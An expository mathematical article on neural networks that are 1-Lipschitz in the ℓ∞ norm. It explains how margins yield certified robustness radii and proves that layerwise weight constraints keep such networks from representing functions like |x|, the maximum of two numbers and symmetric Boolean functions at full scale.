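# Representational limits of neural networks that are 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm

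## What does a Lipschitz bound in the ℓ∞ norm guarantee?

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast a function's output can change when its input changes. For a neural network that classifies images, we can use such a bound to compute a distance from a given image within which provably no change to the pixels can alter the class the network assigns. The ℓ∞ norm (pronounced "ell-infinity") measures this distance as the largest change to any one pixel value. Networks with a built-in bound in this norm take little computation to certify, but in their usual form they are surprisingly bad at representing simple functions, including the maximum of two numbers.

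### Adversarial perturbations and how to measure them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model get the input wrong. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues, two groups independently discovered such perturbations in 2013 and 2014. One of them coined the name "adversarial example" for an altered image that looks the same to a person but that the classifier gets wrong. The problem has persisted through several generations of models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows altered images misleading commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including one case in which all three described a panda as a dog.

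To prove anything about small changes one has to fix what "small" means. Write the perturbation as a list of numbers δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d), one for each input value. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value in the list, and its ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|  and  ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²).

The perturbation (0.03, −0.01, 0.02) has ℓ∞ norm 0.03 and ℓ2 norm about 0.037. Adding more nonzero entries of size 0.03 or less would increase the ℓ2 norm without changing the ℓ∞ norm.

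Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which experimenters usually rescale to the range from 0 to 1. The most common budget for an adversary, ε = 8/255, therefore allows every colour value of every pixel to shift by up to 8 steps at once. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives it as the typical budget for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and gives a much larger 0.3 for the handwritten digits of MNIST. *SORA* (2026) still uses 8/255 for most of its datasets. The choice has some perceptual justification. According to *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), CIFAR-10 images altered within 8/255 look much like the originals, while changes at 32/255 are plain to see and often alter the class that a person would name.

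*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses an ℓ∞ budget as a stand-in for "visually indistinguishable" but acknowledges that such distances measure perceptual similarity poorly. Slight geometric transformations of an image can also fool a classifier, and an ℓ∞ guarantee covers them only if they change no pixel value by more than ε.

Testing against known attacks cannot prove that a classifier is robust, because a better attack may succeed. Brau and colleagues therefore distinguish robustness from certifiability. A network may be very hard to fool even if no one can prove it. Certification may also be easy for a network whose predictions are stable only in tiny regions around its inputs. The certified radius of an input is a perturbation size below which the prediction provably stays the same. The true robust radius, the distance to the nearest input with a different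 prediction, may be larger.

A certificate guarantees that a network's prediction will not change within the certified radius, but the prediction may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at ε is the share that it classifies correctly *and* with a certified radius of at least ε. It can never exceed clean accuracy, and it is a lower bound on the network's accuracy under the worst possible attack of size ε.

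### From margin to certificate

A function f is L-Lipschitz in a given norm if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The smallest L for which this holds is the function's Lipschitz constant. A 1-Lipschitz function never changes its output by more than its input changes. In the ℓ∞ norm, this means that no single output value can change by more than the largest change in any input value.

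A classifier of the usual kind computes one score for each class and picks the class with the highest. The gap between the highest score and the second highest is the margin. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, combined the margin with the Lipschitz constant to get a cheap lower bound on the size of any perturbation that can fool a network. In the ℓ∞ norm the argument takes three lines. Suppose the network is 1-Lipschitz and has margin m at the input x, and let an adversary change every input value by less than m/2. Then every score changes by less than m/2. The winning score falls by less than m/2 and any rival rises by less than m/2, so the rival cannot close a gap of at least m. The prediction stays the same for every perturbation with

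‖δ‖∞ < m/2,

or m/(2L) if the Lipschitz constant is L.

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network scores a photograph 0.62 for cat, 0.50 for dog and 0.11 for frog. The margin is the gap between the top two scores, so the frog score doesn't affect it. Here the margin is 0.12 and the certified radius is half that, 0.06 or about 15/255, which covers the budget of 8/255. If the dog score were 0.57, the margin would be 0.05 and the radius 0.025, a little over 6/255. The image would then not count towards certified accuracy at 8/255. There may be no attack within the budget, but the Lipschitz bound does not rule one out. To count, an image needs a margin above 16/255, or about 0.063.

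The radius in the Euclidean version differs by a constant factor. To overturn a prediction, an adversary must make two scores meet, and the smallest output change that does this lowers one by m/2 and raises the other by m/2. This change has size m/2 in the ℓ∞ norm and √((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2 in the Euclidean norm, so a network that is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm keeps its prediction as long as ‖δ‖₂ < m/√2. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves both cases at once, with the factor 2^(1/p)/2 for a general ℓp norm. For the photograph with margin 0.12, the Euclidean radius is about 0.085. This is not a stronger guarantee than 0.06 in ℓ∞, because 0.085 limits the length of the whole perturbation, and small changes to thousands of pixel values can together exceed it.

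Zhang and colleagues also show that the Lipschitz property alone cannot give better factors. For example, a network with one input x and scores x and −x is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞. Its margin at x = 0.3 is 0.6, so the certificate guarantees that the predicted class stays the same for input changes smaller than 0.3. A change of −0.3 moves the input to zero, where the scores tie.

A margin guarantees a robustness radius only when there is a known Lipschitz constant to divide it by. Brau and colleagues plotted how the margin falls around one CIFAR-10 image for an ordinary ResNet-56 and for a Lipschitz-bounded network. The ResNet's margin was 10.2 at the image and fell to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. The bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

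### Getting the bound from the layers

The certificate needs a network with a known Lipschitz constant, and the standard way to get one is to control each layer separately. Most layers are affine: they multiply their input by a matrix W of weights and add a vector b of constants, the biases. The biases cancel when one subtracts two outputs, so only W matters. If every input value changes by at most ε, the i-th output changes by

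|Wᵢ₁δ₁ + … + Wᵢ_dδ_d| ≤ (|Wᵢ₁| + … + |Wᵢ_d|) · ε.

An adversary can reach this limit by giving each δⱼ the size ε and the sign of the weight Wᵢⱼ. The layer's Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm is therefore exactly the largest row sum of absolute values in W, called the matrix ∞-norm and written ‖W‖∞. A matrix with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (0.3, 0.6) has absolute row sums 1.0 and 0.9, so its norm is 1. The Euclidean equivalent is the spectral norm, the largest singular value of the matrix, which takes more work to compute.

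Activation functions between the affine layers make the network nonlinear. The most common is the ReLU, relu(t) = max(t, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. It never increases the distance between two numbers, so the map that applies it to each coordinate of a vector is 1-Lipschitz in every ℓp norm.

Lipschitz constants multiply when one function feeds into another. If f has constant L_f and g has constant L_g, then f stretches the difference between x and x′ by a factor of at most L_f, and g stretches the resulting difference between f(x) and f(x′) by a factor of at most L_g. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states this rule for all ℓp norms. The product of the layers' constants, called the layerwise bound, is therefore an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. If every layer has a constant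 of at most 1, so does the network.

Zhang and colleagues call a network a standard Lipschitz network when it follows this recipe in the ℓ∞ norm. Layer l computes

x⁽ˡ⁾ = σ⁽ˡ⁾(W⁽ˡ⁾x⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾), with ‖W⁽ˡ⁾‖∞ ≤ 1,

where σ⁽ˡ⁾ is any 1-Lipschitz function of one variable that acts on each coordinate separately. The last layer usually has no activation. Convolutions, the layers typical of image classifiers, are affine and fit the definition. The attention layers of language models do not, since, as Brau and colleagues explain, ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant at all.

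### The true constant and the layerwise bound

The layerwise bound can be far above the network's actual Lipschitz constant. The maximum of two numbers shows how. One can write it as

max(a, b) = b + relu(a − b),

and a small ReLU network can compute it with the hidden units relu(a − b), relu(b) and relu(−b), of which the output layer adds the first two and subtracts the third. The hidden layer has a largest row sum of 2 and the output layer a row sum of 3, so the layerwise bound is 6. The true constant is 1, because changing both numbers by at most ε changes the larger one by at most ε. Anyone who certifies this network by its layers gets a sixth of the radius that the function deserves. Other choices of weights for the same function lower the product, but never to 1, as Zhang and colleagues proved for every activation that acts coordinate by coordinate.

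The discrepancy arises because each layer's constant describes only that layer's worst case. The input change with the largest effect on one layer need not produce the change with the largest effect on the next, but the product is exact only if all the worst cases coincide. In the example, one of relu(b) and relu(−b) is always zero, so they can't both change by as much as b does, yet the row sum of 3 includes the full change in each.

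Why not work with the true constant, then? As far as representation goes, nothing stands in the way. Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues (2022), in *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks*, show that ReLU networks whose true constant is at most 1 can come arbitrarily close to every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a closed, bounded domain. This holds for every ℓp norm, ℓ∞ included. Their construction starts from sample points xᵢ with the values yᵢ of the function to be approximated. For each pair of points they take an affine function g_ij that passes through both values and is no steeper than it has to be. In the ℓ∞ norm it varies along only one coordinate, the one in which the two points differ most. The combined function

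g(x) = minᵢ maxⱼ g_ij(x)

then passes through every sample. The inner maximum for point i equals yᵢ at xᵢ and is at least yⱼ at every other sample xⱼ, so the outer minimum hits each value exactly. Taking maxima and minima never raises the Lipschitz constant. Both g and the target are 1-Lipschitz and agree at the samples, so if every point of the domain lies within distance h of a sample, they differ by at most 2h anywhere. ReLU networks can compute maxima and minima of affine functions exactly, which completes the argument.

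*Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions* (Eckstein, 2020) had already reached a similar conclusion for networks with one hidden layer and any norm on the input. The width of these networks depends on the desired accuracy but not on the function. Classifiers with several scores are no harder to handle in ℓ∞, because the norm of the output is the largest absolute value among its entries. One can therefore build a network for each score and run them side by side.

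This route is blocked because the Lipschitz constant is hard to compute. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Virmaux and Scaman, 2018) proves that finding the exact Euclidean constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for all such networks unless P = NP. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to every ℓp norm, including ℓ∞. Approximation is also hard in general. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) shows that, under a common assumption of complexity theory, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an estimate of the ℓ∞ constant even to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. These are worst-case theorems, and a particular network may be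 easier. Still, Neumayer and colleagues conclude that their density result has limited practical relevance, because a training procedure cannot enforce the constraint without a way to check it.

There is some irony in the construction as well. It consists of maxima and minima, the very functions for which the layerwise bound overshoots.

### What the constraint leaves alone

A network with a small Lipschitz constant can still draw complex boundaries between classes, as Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) show in *Pay attention to your loss*. Every ordinary network g has some finite Lipschitz constant L, so g/L is 1-Lipschitz. Dividing all scores by the same positive number does not change which is highest, so g/L makes the same decisions as g, with the same accuracy and the same true robust radius at every input. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100,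 a dataset with a hundred classes, with its labels replaced by random ones. Their experiments and theorems concern the Euclidean norm, but the rescaling argument works in any norm.

Rescaling also works for the layerwise constraint. In any ReLU network, we can divide each weight matrix by its own ∞-norm and each bias by the product of the norms up to that layer. Because the ReLU commutes with multiplication by a positive number, the result is a standard Lipschitz network that computes the old scores divided by the old layerwise bound. The decisions stay the same, but the margins shrink by the same factor, so the certificates are the same as if we had kept the original weights and divided the margin by the bound.

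The limitation therefore affects only margins and certificates. For a two-class problem with a given boundary, the ideal score is the signed distance to that boundary in the chosen norm, positive on one side and negative on the other. This function is 1-Lipschitz, and its absolute value at any input is the true robust radius, so a certificate based on it gives the full radius. A network that can produce only a sixth of the signed distance has the same boundary but certifies only a sixth of the radius. Béthune and colleagues are right that the constraint does not limit which classifiers a network can express, but certified accuracy also depends on whether the network can express the signed distance at full scale.

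When every layer of a network has to respect the Lipschitz bound by itself, the norm determines which 1-Lipschitz functions the network can approximate. In *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks*, Goujon (2026) proved that ReLU networks with spectral norms of at most 1 can approximate every function that is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm. For the ℓ∞ norm, Neumayer and colleagues had already found 1-Lipschitz functions that ReLU networks of any size cannot approximate if each layer has to satisfy the bound in that norm.

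## Why can ReLU networks with ℓ∞-bounded weights not represent |x|?

ReLU networks under the ℓ∞ constraint cannot approximate the absolute value |x|, a function with a single input and a single corner. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) discovered this limit in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*.

Without the constraint, two hidden units are enough:

|x| = relu(x) + relu(−x).

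The hidden layer has weights 1 and −1 in separate rows, so its ∞-norm is 1. The output layer has the single row (1, 1), whose norm is 2, so the layerwise bound is 2 even though |x| is 1-Lipschitz. As in the network for the maximum, the row sum counts two units that are never both positive. Halving the output weights satisfies the constraint, but the network then computes |x|/2.

A cleverer network with more units or layers might seem able to do better. Huster and colleagues proved that none can.

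### How far the slope travels

Their proof follows a network along a straight line through its input space, on which no input value changes faster than the position t along the line. The output is then a piecewise linear function f of t, and its slope f′ changes only at finitely many corners. They define the intrinsic variability of the slope as

I(f′) = V(f′) + |f′(−∞)| + |f′(+∞)|.

V(f′) is the total variation, the sum of the sizes of all changes in slope. The other two terms are the sizes of the slope at the far left and the far right. Together, I(f′) is the total distance the slope moves if it starts at zero, runs through its values from left to right and returns to zero. For both t and relu(t), the slope goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, a distance of 2. For |t|, it goes from 0 to −1, then to 1, then back to 0, a distance of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

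A network combines its units through weighted sums and ReLUs. If f is a weighted sum Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ, then I(f′) ≤ Σᵢ |wᵢ| · I(fᵢ′) by the triangle inequality.

The ReLU never increases intrinsic variability. Where f is negative, the ReLU replaces both its value and its slope with zero. Suppose f drops below zero with slope −a and later rises back above zero with slope b. Between those points, the slope of f must change by at least a + b in total. After the ReLU, the slope changes from −a to 0 and then from 0 to b, a total of exactly a + b. The argument also holds if f stays negative indefinitely on one side, because the definition includes the end slopes and so treats the slope as starting and ending at zero. Without the end slopes, the ReLU would increase the variation of the function t from 0 to 1.

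The rest is bookkeeping. Along the line, every input value has a slope of size at most 1 and therefore an intrinsic variability of at most 2. Each layer can multiply the largest intrinsic variability among its units by at most its ∞-norm. For a network with layerwise bound k, this gives

I(f′) ≤ 2 · ‖W⁽¹⁾‖∞ · ‖W⁽²⁾‖∞ · … · ‖W⁽ⁿ⁾‖∞ ≤ 2k.

Since |x| has intrinsic variability 4, k must be at least 2, and no network does better than the two-unit network. The inequality doesn't depend on width or depth, so the same bound applies to larger networks.

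Functions with more corners can require larger layerwise bounds. A zigzag with n corners and slopes alternating between 1 and −1 has intrinsic variability 2n + 2, so any ReLU network that computes it has a layerwise bound of at least n + 1. A certificate based on that bound gives at most 1/(n + 1) of the radius given by the function's true Lipschitz constant, which is 1. Huster and colleagues note that no finite bound is enough for sin(x), because it oscillates forever. The theorem also covers functions of several inputs. Along the line a = t, b = −t, the maximum of a and b equals |t|, so every ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers has a layerwise bound of at least 2.

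### Underfitting on MNIST

How much this matters for real classifiers depends on what certificates are possible in principle. Huster and colleagues show that if examples of different classes are always more than c apart, some (2/c)-Lipschitz function classifies every example correctly with a certified radius of c/2. The function is 1 at the examples of one class and −1 at those of the other, and its magnitude falls to zero at distance c/2 from each. In MNIST, 95% of the images are at least 0.98 away from the nearest image of another class in the ℓ∞ norm, which would allow a radius of 0.49. For CIFAR-10 the distance is 0.392 and the radius 0.196, or about 50/255. These radii show what the training data allow, though Huster and colleagues concede that such a function would probably do badly on new images.

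They then trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 ReLU units on MNIST, penalizing the product of the two layers' norms, and certified its robustness with the layerwise bound. The penalty enlarged the region in which they could certify robustness, but heavier penalties lowered accuracy on unaltered images and eventually stopped enlarging the region. The certified regions stayed far smaller than the distances between images allow.

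The pattern was the same on the training and test images, which suggests underfitting, since an overfitted network would have strong certificates on training images and weak ones on new images. Adding layers hardly helped. Deeper networks were difficult to optimise with the ℓ∞ penalty and improved only mildly with a Euclidean penalty.

Poor optimisation could also explain some of this. However, when Huster and colleagues used a tighter bound that treats both layers together, the trained network had an intrinsic variability above 2k along one line they examined. No network with a layerwise bound of k can compute such a function, so the trained network used the extra freedom that the tighter bound allowed.

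### Slope that bounded layers cannot restore

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, explain the failure through the gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient of a network with L layers and a single output is a product,

∇f = W⁽ᴸ⁾ D⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ W⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ … D⁽¹⁾ W⁽¹⁾,

where each D is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of the activations at the current input. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, no factor can make the gradient larger. A function like |x|, whose slope has size 1 everywhere except at the corner, therefore needs every factor to preserve the gradient's size. A ReLU unit in its flat part passes on no gradient at all, and the other layers can't amplify what is left. As Goujon puts it, the ReLU trades slope for nonlinearity, since a network can bend a function only by sending some inputs through the flat part.

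For the Euclidean norm, Anil and colleagues proved that a network with monotone (never decreasing) activations and spectral norms of at most 1 computes a linear function plus a constant if its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. The proof works backward from the output. Every hidden unit with a nonzero weight in the last layer must have slope 1 at almost every input, or some of the gradient would be lost. An activation with slope 1 throughout only adds a constant, so the last two affine layers merge into one. Repeating this step removes all the activations. According to Zhang and colleagues, the argument can be extended to the ℓ∞ norm with some effort.

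Anil and colleagues also saw the trade-off in trained networks. In an ordinary ReLU network trained on MNIST, almost no unit was active on more than 40% of the images. Under a tight Lipschitz constraint, many more units stayed active, and up to about 10% were active on every image and so contributed no nonlinearity. Even then, a ReLU network allowed a Lipschitz constant of 10 reached only about 8. They also trained networks to approximate a cone of slope 1, with a perfect fit scored as 1. With 128 inputs, ReLU networks scored 0.51 with three layers and 0.60 with seven. The constraints in all these experiments were Euclidean.

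Neumayer and colleagues made the argument more precise and extended it to every ℓp norm with p > 1, including ℓ∞, where a slope of 1 means that the absolute partial derivatives add up to 1. Their result covers any piecewise linear activation that has slope 1 on a single interval and slopes of absolute value at most some c < 1 elsewhere, such as the ReLU or the leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs. A network with such activations and norm-bounded weights has at most one affine piece with full slope. The proof adds one layer at a time. A piece of the enlarged network keeps full slope only if the later layers are on their own full-slope piece and every unit whose value affects the output there is in the interval where its activation has slope 1. Only one affine piece can meet both conditions.

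This excludes |x|, which has two pieces of full slope. It also excludes a triangular hat with sides of slope 1 and −1, and soft thresholding, which moves every number towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero.

This argument rules out only exact representation. It still allows a network with one piece of slope 1 and another of slope −0.999, which would be close to |x| on any moderate interval. Goujon's theorem shows that such approximations exist in the Euclidean norm, so the loss of slope cannot by itself explain why approximation fails in ℓ∞. Huster and colleagues remark that their limit carries over to the Euclidean norm because the spectral norm of a matrix never exceeds its ∞-norm. Goujon's theorem contradicts this conclusion, and the inequality is also false, since a matrix with one column and the entries 1 and 1 has ∞-norm 1 and spectral norm √2.

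### From exact representation to approximation

For the ℓ∞ constraint, intrinsic variability does rule out approximation. Neumayer and colleagues proved this using only V(f′), which they call the second-order total variation of f. Huster and colleagues' theorem implies that V(f′) is at most 2 along every such line for a standard Lipschitz network with ReLU activations, however deep. Neumayer and colleagues showed that the same limit holds for any function that these networks approach uniformly, meaning that the largest error goes to zero.

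An elementary version of the argument keeps the end slopes. Choose points t₀ < t₁ < … < tₙ along the line and let sᵢ be the average slope of the network between tᵢ₋₁ and tᵢ. An average slope is never above the largest slope on its interval or below the smallest, so the averages cannot travel farther than the slope itself:

|s₁| + |s₂ − s₁| + … + |sₙ − sₙ₋₁| + |sₙ| ≤ I(f′) ≤ 2.

The left-hand side depends only on the network's values at finitely many points. If a sequence of networks approaches some function, their values at these points approach the function's values, so the function must satisfy the same inequality. This holds even if the networks grow without limit.

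Suppose a network approximates |x| on the interval from −1 to 1 with an error of at most e. It must fall by at least 1 − 2e between −1 and 0, and rise by at least 1 − 2e between 0 and 1. Its slope therefore goes from zero to an average of −(1 − 2e) or lower, then to an average of 1 − 2e or higher, and back to zero, which is a total change of at least 4(1 − 2e). This total can't exceed 2, so e is at least 1/4. The network |x|/2 + 1/4 satisfies the constraint and has an error of exactly 1/4, the smallest possible, compared with 1/2 for the constant 1/2.

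We need the end slopes to rule out |x|, because its slope changes by exactly 2, which the bound on V(f′) alone permits. That bound can exclude only functions with more corners, such as a zigzag with slopes 1, −1 and 1, whose slope changes by 4 in total.

### Better activations

The picture is very different when the activation itself is an absolute value. Neumayer and colleagues consider a network with one active unit per layer, a weight of 1 and the activation |x| − 1/2ᵏ in layer k. The first layer turns the line into a V that crosses zero at −1/2 and 1/2. The next takes the absolute value, which folds the part below zero upwards and makes a W with four pieces. Each further layer doubles the number of pieces, and all of them have slope 1 or −1. After n layers there are 2ⁿ − 1 corners, at each of which the slope changes by 2, so the second-order total variation is

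2(2ⁿ − 1).

With ten layers it is 2,046, while ReLU networks stay at 2 or below.

A ReLU network can build the same sawtooth with two units per fold, but each fold doubles the layerwise bound, so n folds raise it to 2ⁿ. No ReLU network can achieve a smaller bound, because the sawtooth has intrinsic variability 2ⁿ⁺¹ when the end slopes are included, which requires k to be at least 2ⁿ.

The layerwise bound can grow like this even when the function doesn't become any more complex. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*, give the example of a tent on the interval from 0 to 1,

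1/2 − relu(x − 1/2) − relu(1/2 − x).

The tent function rises with slope 1 to a height of 1/2 and falls again. It leaves numbers between 0 and 1/2 unchanged, so composing m tents gives the same 1-Lipschitz tent, but the layerwise bound for the composition is 2ᵐ. Shi and colleagues calculate this bound with spectral norms, and ∞-norms give the same result.

Neumayer and colleagues studied networks whose activations are learnable linear splines, which are continuous piecewise linear functions of one variable. They proved that, on a bounded domain, networks with norm-bounded weights and 1-Lipschitz splines of at most three pieces can approximate any function that can be approximated under the same weight bounds with arbitrary 1-Lipschitz activations acting on each coordinate separately. This holds for weight constraints in any ℓp norm.

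The key step is to write every 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function g of one variable as a composition of such functions with at most three pieces each. Suppose g reaches its highest value so far at an interior corner a. Let p equal g up to a and then rise with slope 1. Let q leave values up to g(a) unchanged and reproduce the rest of g above that. Applying p and then q gives g, and both have fewer pieces than g. Similar decompositions work at other extreme points, and a function without a suitable corner can be brought into this form using folds with two or three pieces. The network implements the composition as additional layers whose weight matrices are the identity. Because every layer is 1-Lipschitz, later layers do not amplify errors from earlier ones.

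*1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (Prach and Lampert, 2023) proves that, under Euclidean constraints, no activation with two linear pieces can exactly produce an N-shaped function with slopes 1, −1 and 1. If this N shape is itself the activation, with adjustable corners, networks of width two can exactly represent every 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function of one variable, using k + 5 linear layers for a function with k corners.

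For functions of one variable, three-piece splines therefore remove the limit in the ℓ∞ norm too, since piecewise linear functions come arbitrarily close to every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded interval. Neumayer and colleagues left open whether this holds for two or more inputs. Zhang and colleagues have since proved that it does not hold for the ℓ∞ constraint.

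## Why does no elementwise activation function remove the limit?

An elementwise activation, such as the ReLU, acts on each coordinate separately. For networks with a single input, replacing the ReLU with a better elementwise activation is enough to remove the limit. In a 2022 talk, Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with three points on a line, where −1 and 1 belong to class 0 and the point 0 belongs to class 1. Norm-bounded networks with monotone activations cannot certify the best possible radius, 1/2, at all three points. With the absolute value as the activation, a network can give class 1 the score 1/2 − |x| and class 0 the score |x| − 1/2. The margin is 1 at all three points, which certifies the radius of 1/2.

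With two inputs the absolute value already falls short. Neumayer and colleagues use the identity

max(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + |x₁ − x₂|/2,

which describes a network with two hidden units. Each unit has weights of size 1/2 and 1/2, so the hidden layer has an ∞-norm of 1. The output layer adds the two units and has a norm of 2. Halving its weights satisfies the constraint, but the network then computes half the maximum.

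Zhang and colleagues proved that the same limit holds for every elementwise activation, at any width and depth. Their proof tracks how the network's output changes between inputs that consist only of zeros and ones, whereas the proof for the ReLU counted corners.

### Data at the corners of a cube

A Boolean function takes d inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. OR returns 1 if at least one input is 1, and AND returns 1 only if all of them are. Majority returns 1 if at least half of the inputs are 1, and parity returns 1 if the number of ones is odd. Such a function defines a two-class dataset whose examples are the corners of a d-dimensional cube, each labeled with the function's value there.

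This kind of data suits the ℓ∞ norm because any two different corners are exactly 1 apart. They differ by 1 in at least one coordinate and by at most 1 in every other. In the Euclidean norm, two corners that differ in k coordinates are √k apart.

With all examples equally far apart, a large certificate is always possible. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives each class k the score

f_k(x) = −(ℓ∞ distance from x to the nearest example of class k).

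The distance from x to a fixed point changes by at most the distance x moves, and taking a minimum preserves this, so the scores are 1-Lipschitz. At each example, the correct class scores 0 and the other class scores −1, so the margin is 1 and the certified radius is 1/2. No classifier can do better if both labels occur, because cubes of radius greater than 1/2 around two examples with different labels overlap, and the classifier would have to assign both labels to any point in the overlap.

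A radius of 1/2 is therefore achievable for every Boolean function, including complicated ones like parity, so if a 1-Lipschitz network certifies a smaller radius, the cause is something other than the data.

### Adding up changes over several pairs

An ordinary Lipschitz bound compares two inputs at a time. The key lemma of Zhang and colleagues compares several pairs at once. Let uᵢ and vᵢ be the two inputs in pair i, with entries uᵢⱼ and vᵢⱼ. For each input coordinate j, add up how much it changes over all the pairs:

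Cⱼ = Σᵢ |uᵢⱼ − vᵢⱼ|.

Now take a neuron h(x) = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b) whose weights have absolute values that sum to at most 1 and whose activation σ is 1-Lipschitz. The lemma states that

Σᵢ |h(uᵢ) − h(vᵢ)| ≤ max_j Cⱼ.

In words, the neuron's output changes in total by no more than the coordinate that changes most in total.

The proof takes two steps. Because σ never increases a difference and the bias cancels, a single pair satisfies

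|h(uᵢ) − h(vᵢ)| ≤ |w₁| · |uᵢ₁ − vᵢ₁| + … + |w_d| · |uᵢ_d − vᵢ_d|.

The sum over the pairs is at most |w₁|C₁ + … + |w_d|C_d. Since |w₁| + … + |w_d| ≤ 1, this bound is at most the largest Cⱼ.

The same bound holds at every layer. Each output of the first layer changes by at most max Cⱼ in total. These outputs are the inputs of the second layer, so the lemma gives the same limit for every neuron there, and so on up to the output. The limit doesn't depend on the network's width or depth. The activation matters only through its Lipschitz constant, so it may go up and down, have any number of pieces and differ from neuron to neuron.

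For a single pair, the lemma is just the Lipschitz condition, but for several pairs it can be much stronger. If we apply the Lipschitz condition to each pair separately, the limit on the total output change is the sum of each pair's largest coordinate change. The lemma instead adds up the changes in each coordinate across all pairs and uses the largest of these totals as the limit. The two limits are equal if all the pairs change only the same coordinate, which is always true for functions of one variable. The lemma therefore adds nothing for those functions, which is consistent with the success of three-piece splines there. When d pairs each change a different coordinate by 1, the Lipschitz condition allows a total output change of d, while the lemma allows only 1.

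We can also express the restriction through a fixed sensitivity for each input. Replace every weight by its absolute value and multiply the matrices of all the layers. For a network with one output, the result is a single row of non-negative numbers c₁, …, c_d, which add up to at most 1 because every row in every layer does. Applying the first step of the proof layer by layer gives, for any two inputs x and y,

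|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ c₁|x₁ − y₁| + … + c_d|x_d − y_d|.

Each input thus has a share of a total sensitivity of 1, and that share is the same everywhere in the input space. The maximum of two numbers has a sensitivity of 1 to x₁ wherever x₁ is larger and a sensitivity of 1 to x₂ wherever x₂ is larger, so representing it would require shares that add up to 2.

### OR and the maximum of two numbers

Consider a standard Lipschitz network f with two inputs and the pairs (1, 0)–(0, 0) and (0, 1)–(0, 0). The first input changes by 1 in the first pair and stays the same in the second, so C₁ = 1. Likewise C₂ = 1. The lemma gives

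|f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)| + |f(0, 1) − f(0, 0)| ≤ 1,

so the output changes by at most 1/2 over one of the pairs. The maximum changes by 1 over both. On the pair where the network changes by at most 1/2, its errors at the two ends must add up to at least 1/2, and at one end the error is at least 1/4.

No network can get below 1/4, and a very simple one reaches it:

f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1/4.

On the unit square, the maximum of the two inputs exceeds their average by between 0 and 1/2, so the average plus 1/4 approximates the maximum with an error of at most 1/4. This function is affine, so the activations and additional layers of a larger network do not reduce the worst-case error.

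The argument for classification is similar. Suppose a network has to learn OR from the three points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), with scores f₀ and f₁ for the two labels. By the lemma, each score changes by at most 1 in total over the two pairs, so the changes in both scores add up to at most 2. On at least one pair, they add up to at most 1, so the difference f₁ − f₀ also changes by at most 1. The two points in that pair have different labels, so if the network classifies both correctly with a margin of at least m, the difference is at least m at one point and at most −m at the other. Therefore 2m ≤ 1, so m is at most 1/2 and the certified radius is at most 1/4. The nearest-neighbour classifier certifies a radius of 1/2 on the same three points.

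### From two inputs to d

Zhang and colleagues extended the argument to all symmetric Boolean functions, those whose value depends only on how many inputs are 1. OR, AND, majority and parity all belong to this class. For every symmetric function that is not constant, there is a dataset on which no standard Lipschitz network certifies a radius larger than

1/(2d).

The proof starts from a count q for which the label changes between q and q + 1 ones, which must exist because the function is not constant. For OR, q = 0, and for AND, q = d − 1. Zhang and colleagues take all pairs of corners that have q and q + 1 ones and differ in a single input. By symmetry, each input changes in 1/d of the pairs. One pair for each input, d in total, is also enough. Every Cⱼ is then 1, so the changes in the two scores add up to at most 2 over all d pairs, and to at most 2/d over at least one of them. As before,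 the margin is at most half of this, 1/d, and the radius is at most 1/(2d).

For the majority function of three inputs, the pairs (1, 0, 0)–(1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0)–(1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0)–(0, 1, 0) are enough. Each pair changes a different input and takes the number of ones from one to two or from two to one. These four points limit the certified radius to 1/6.

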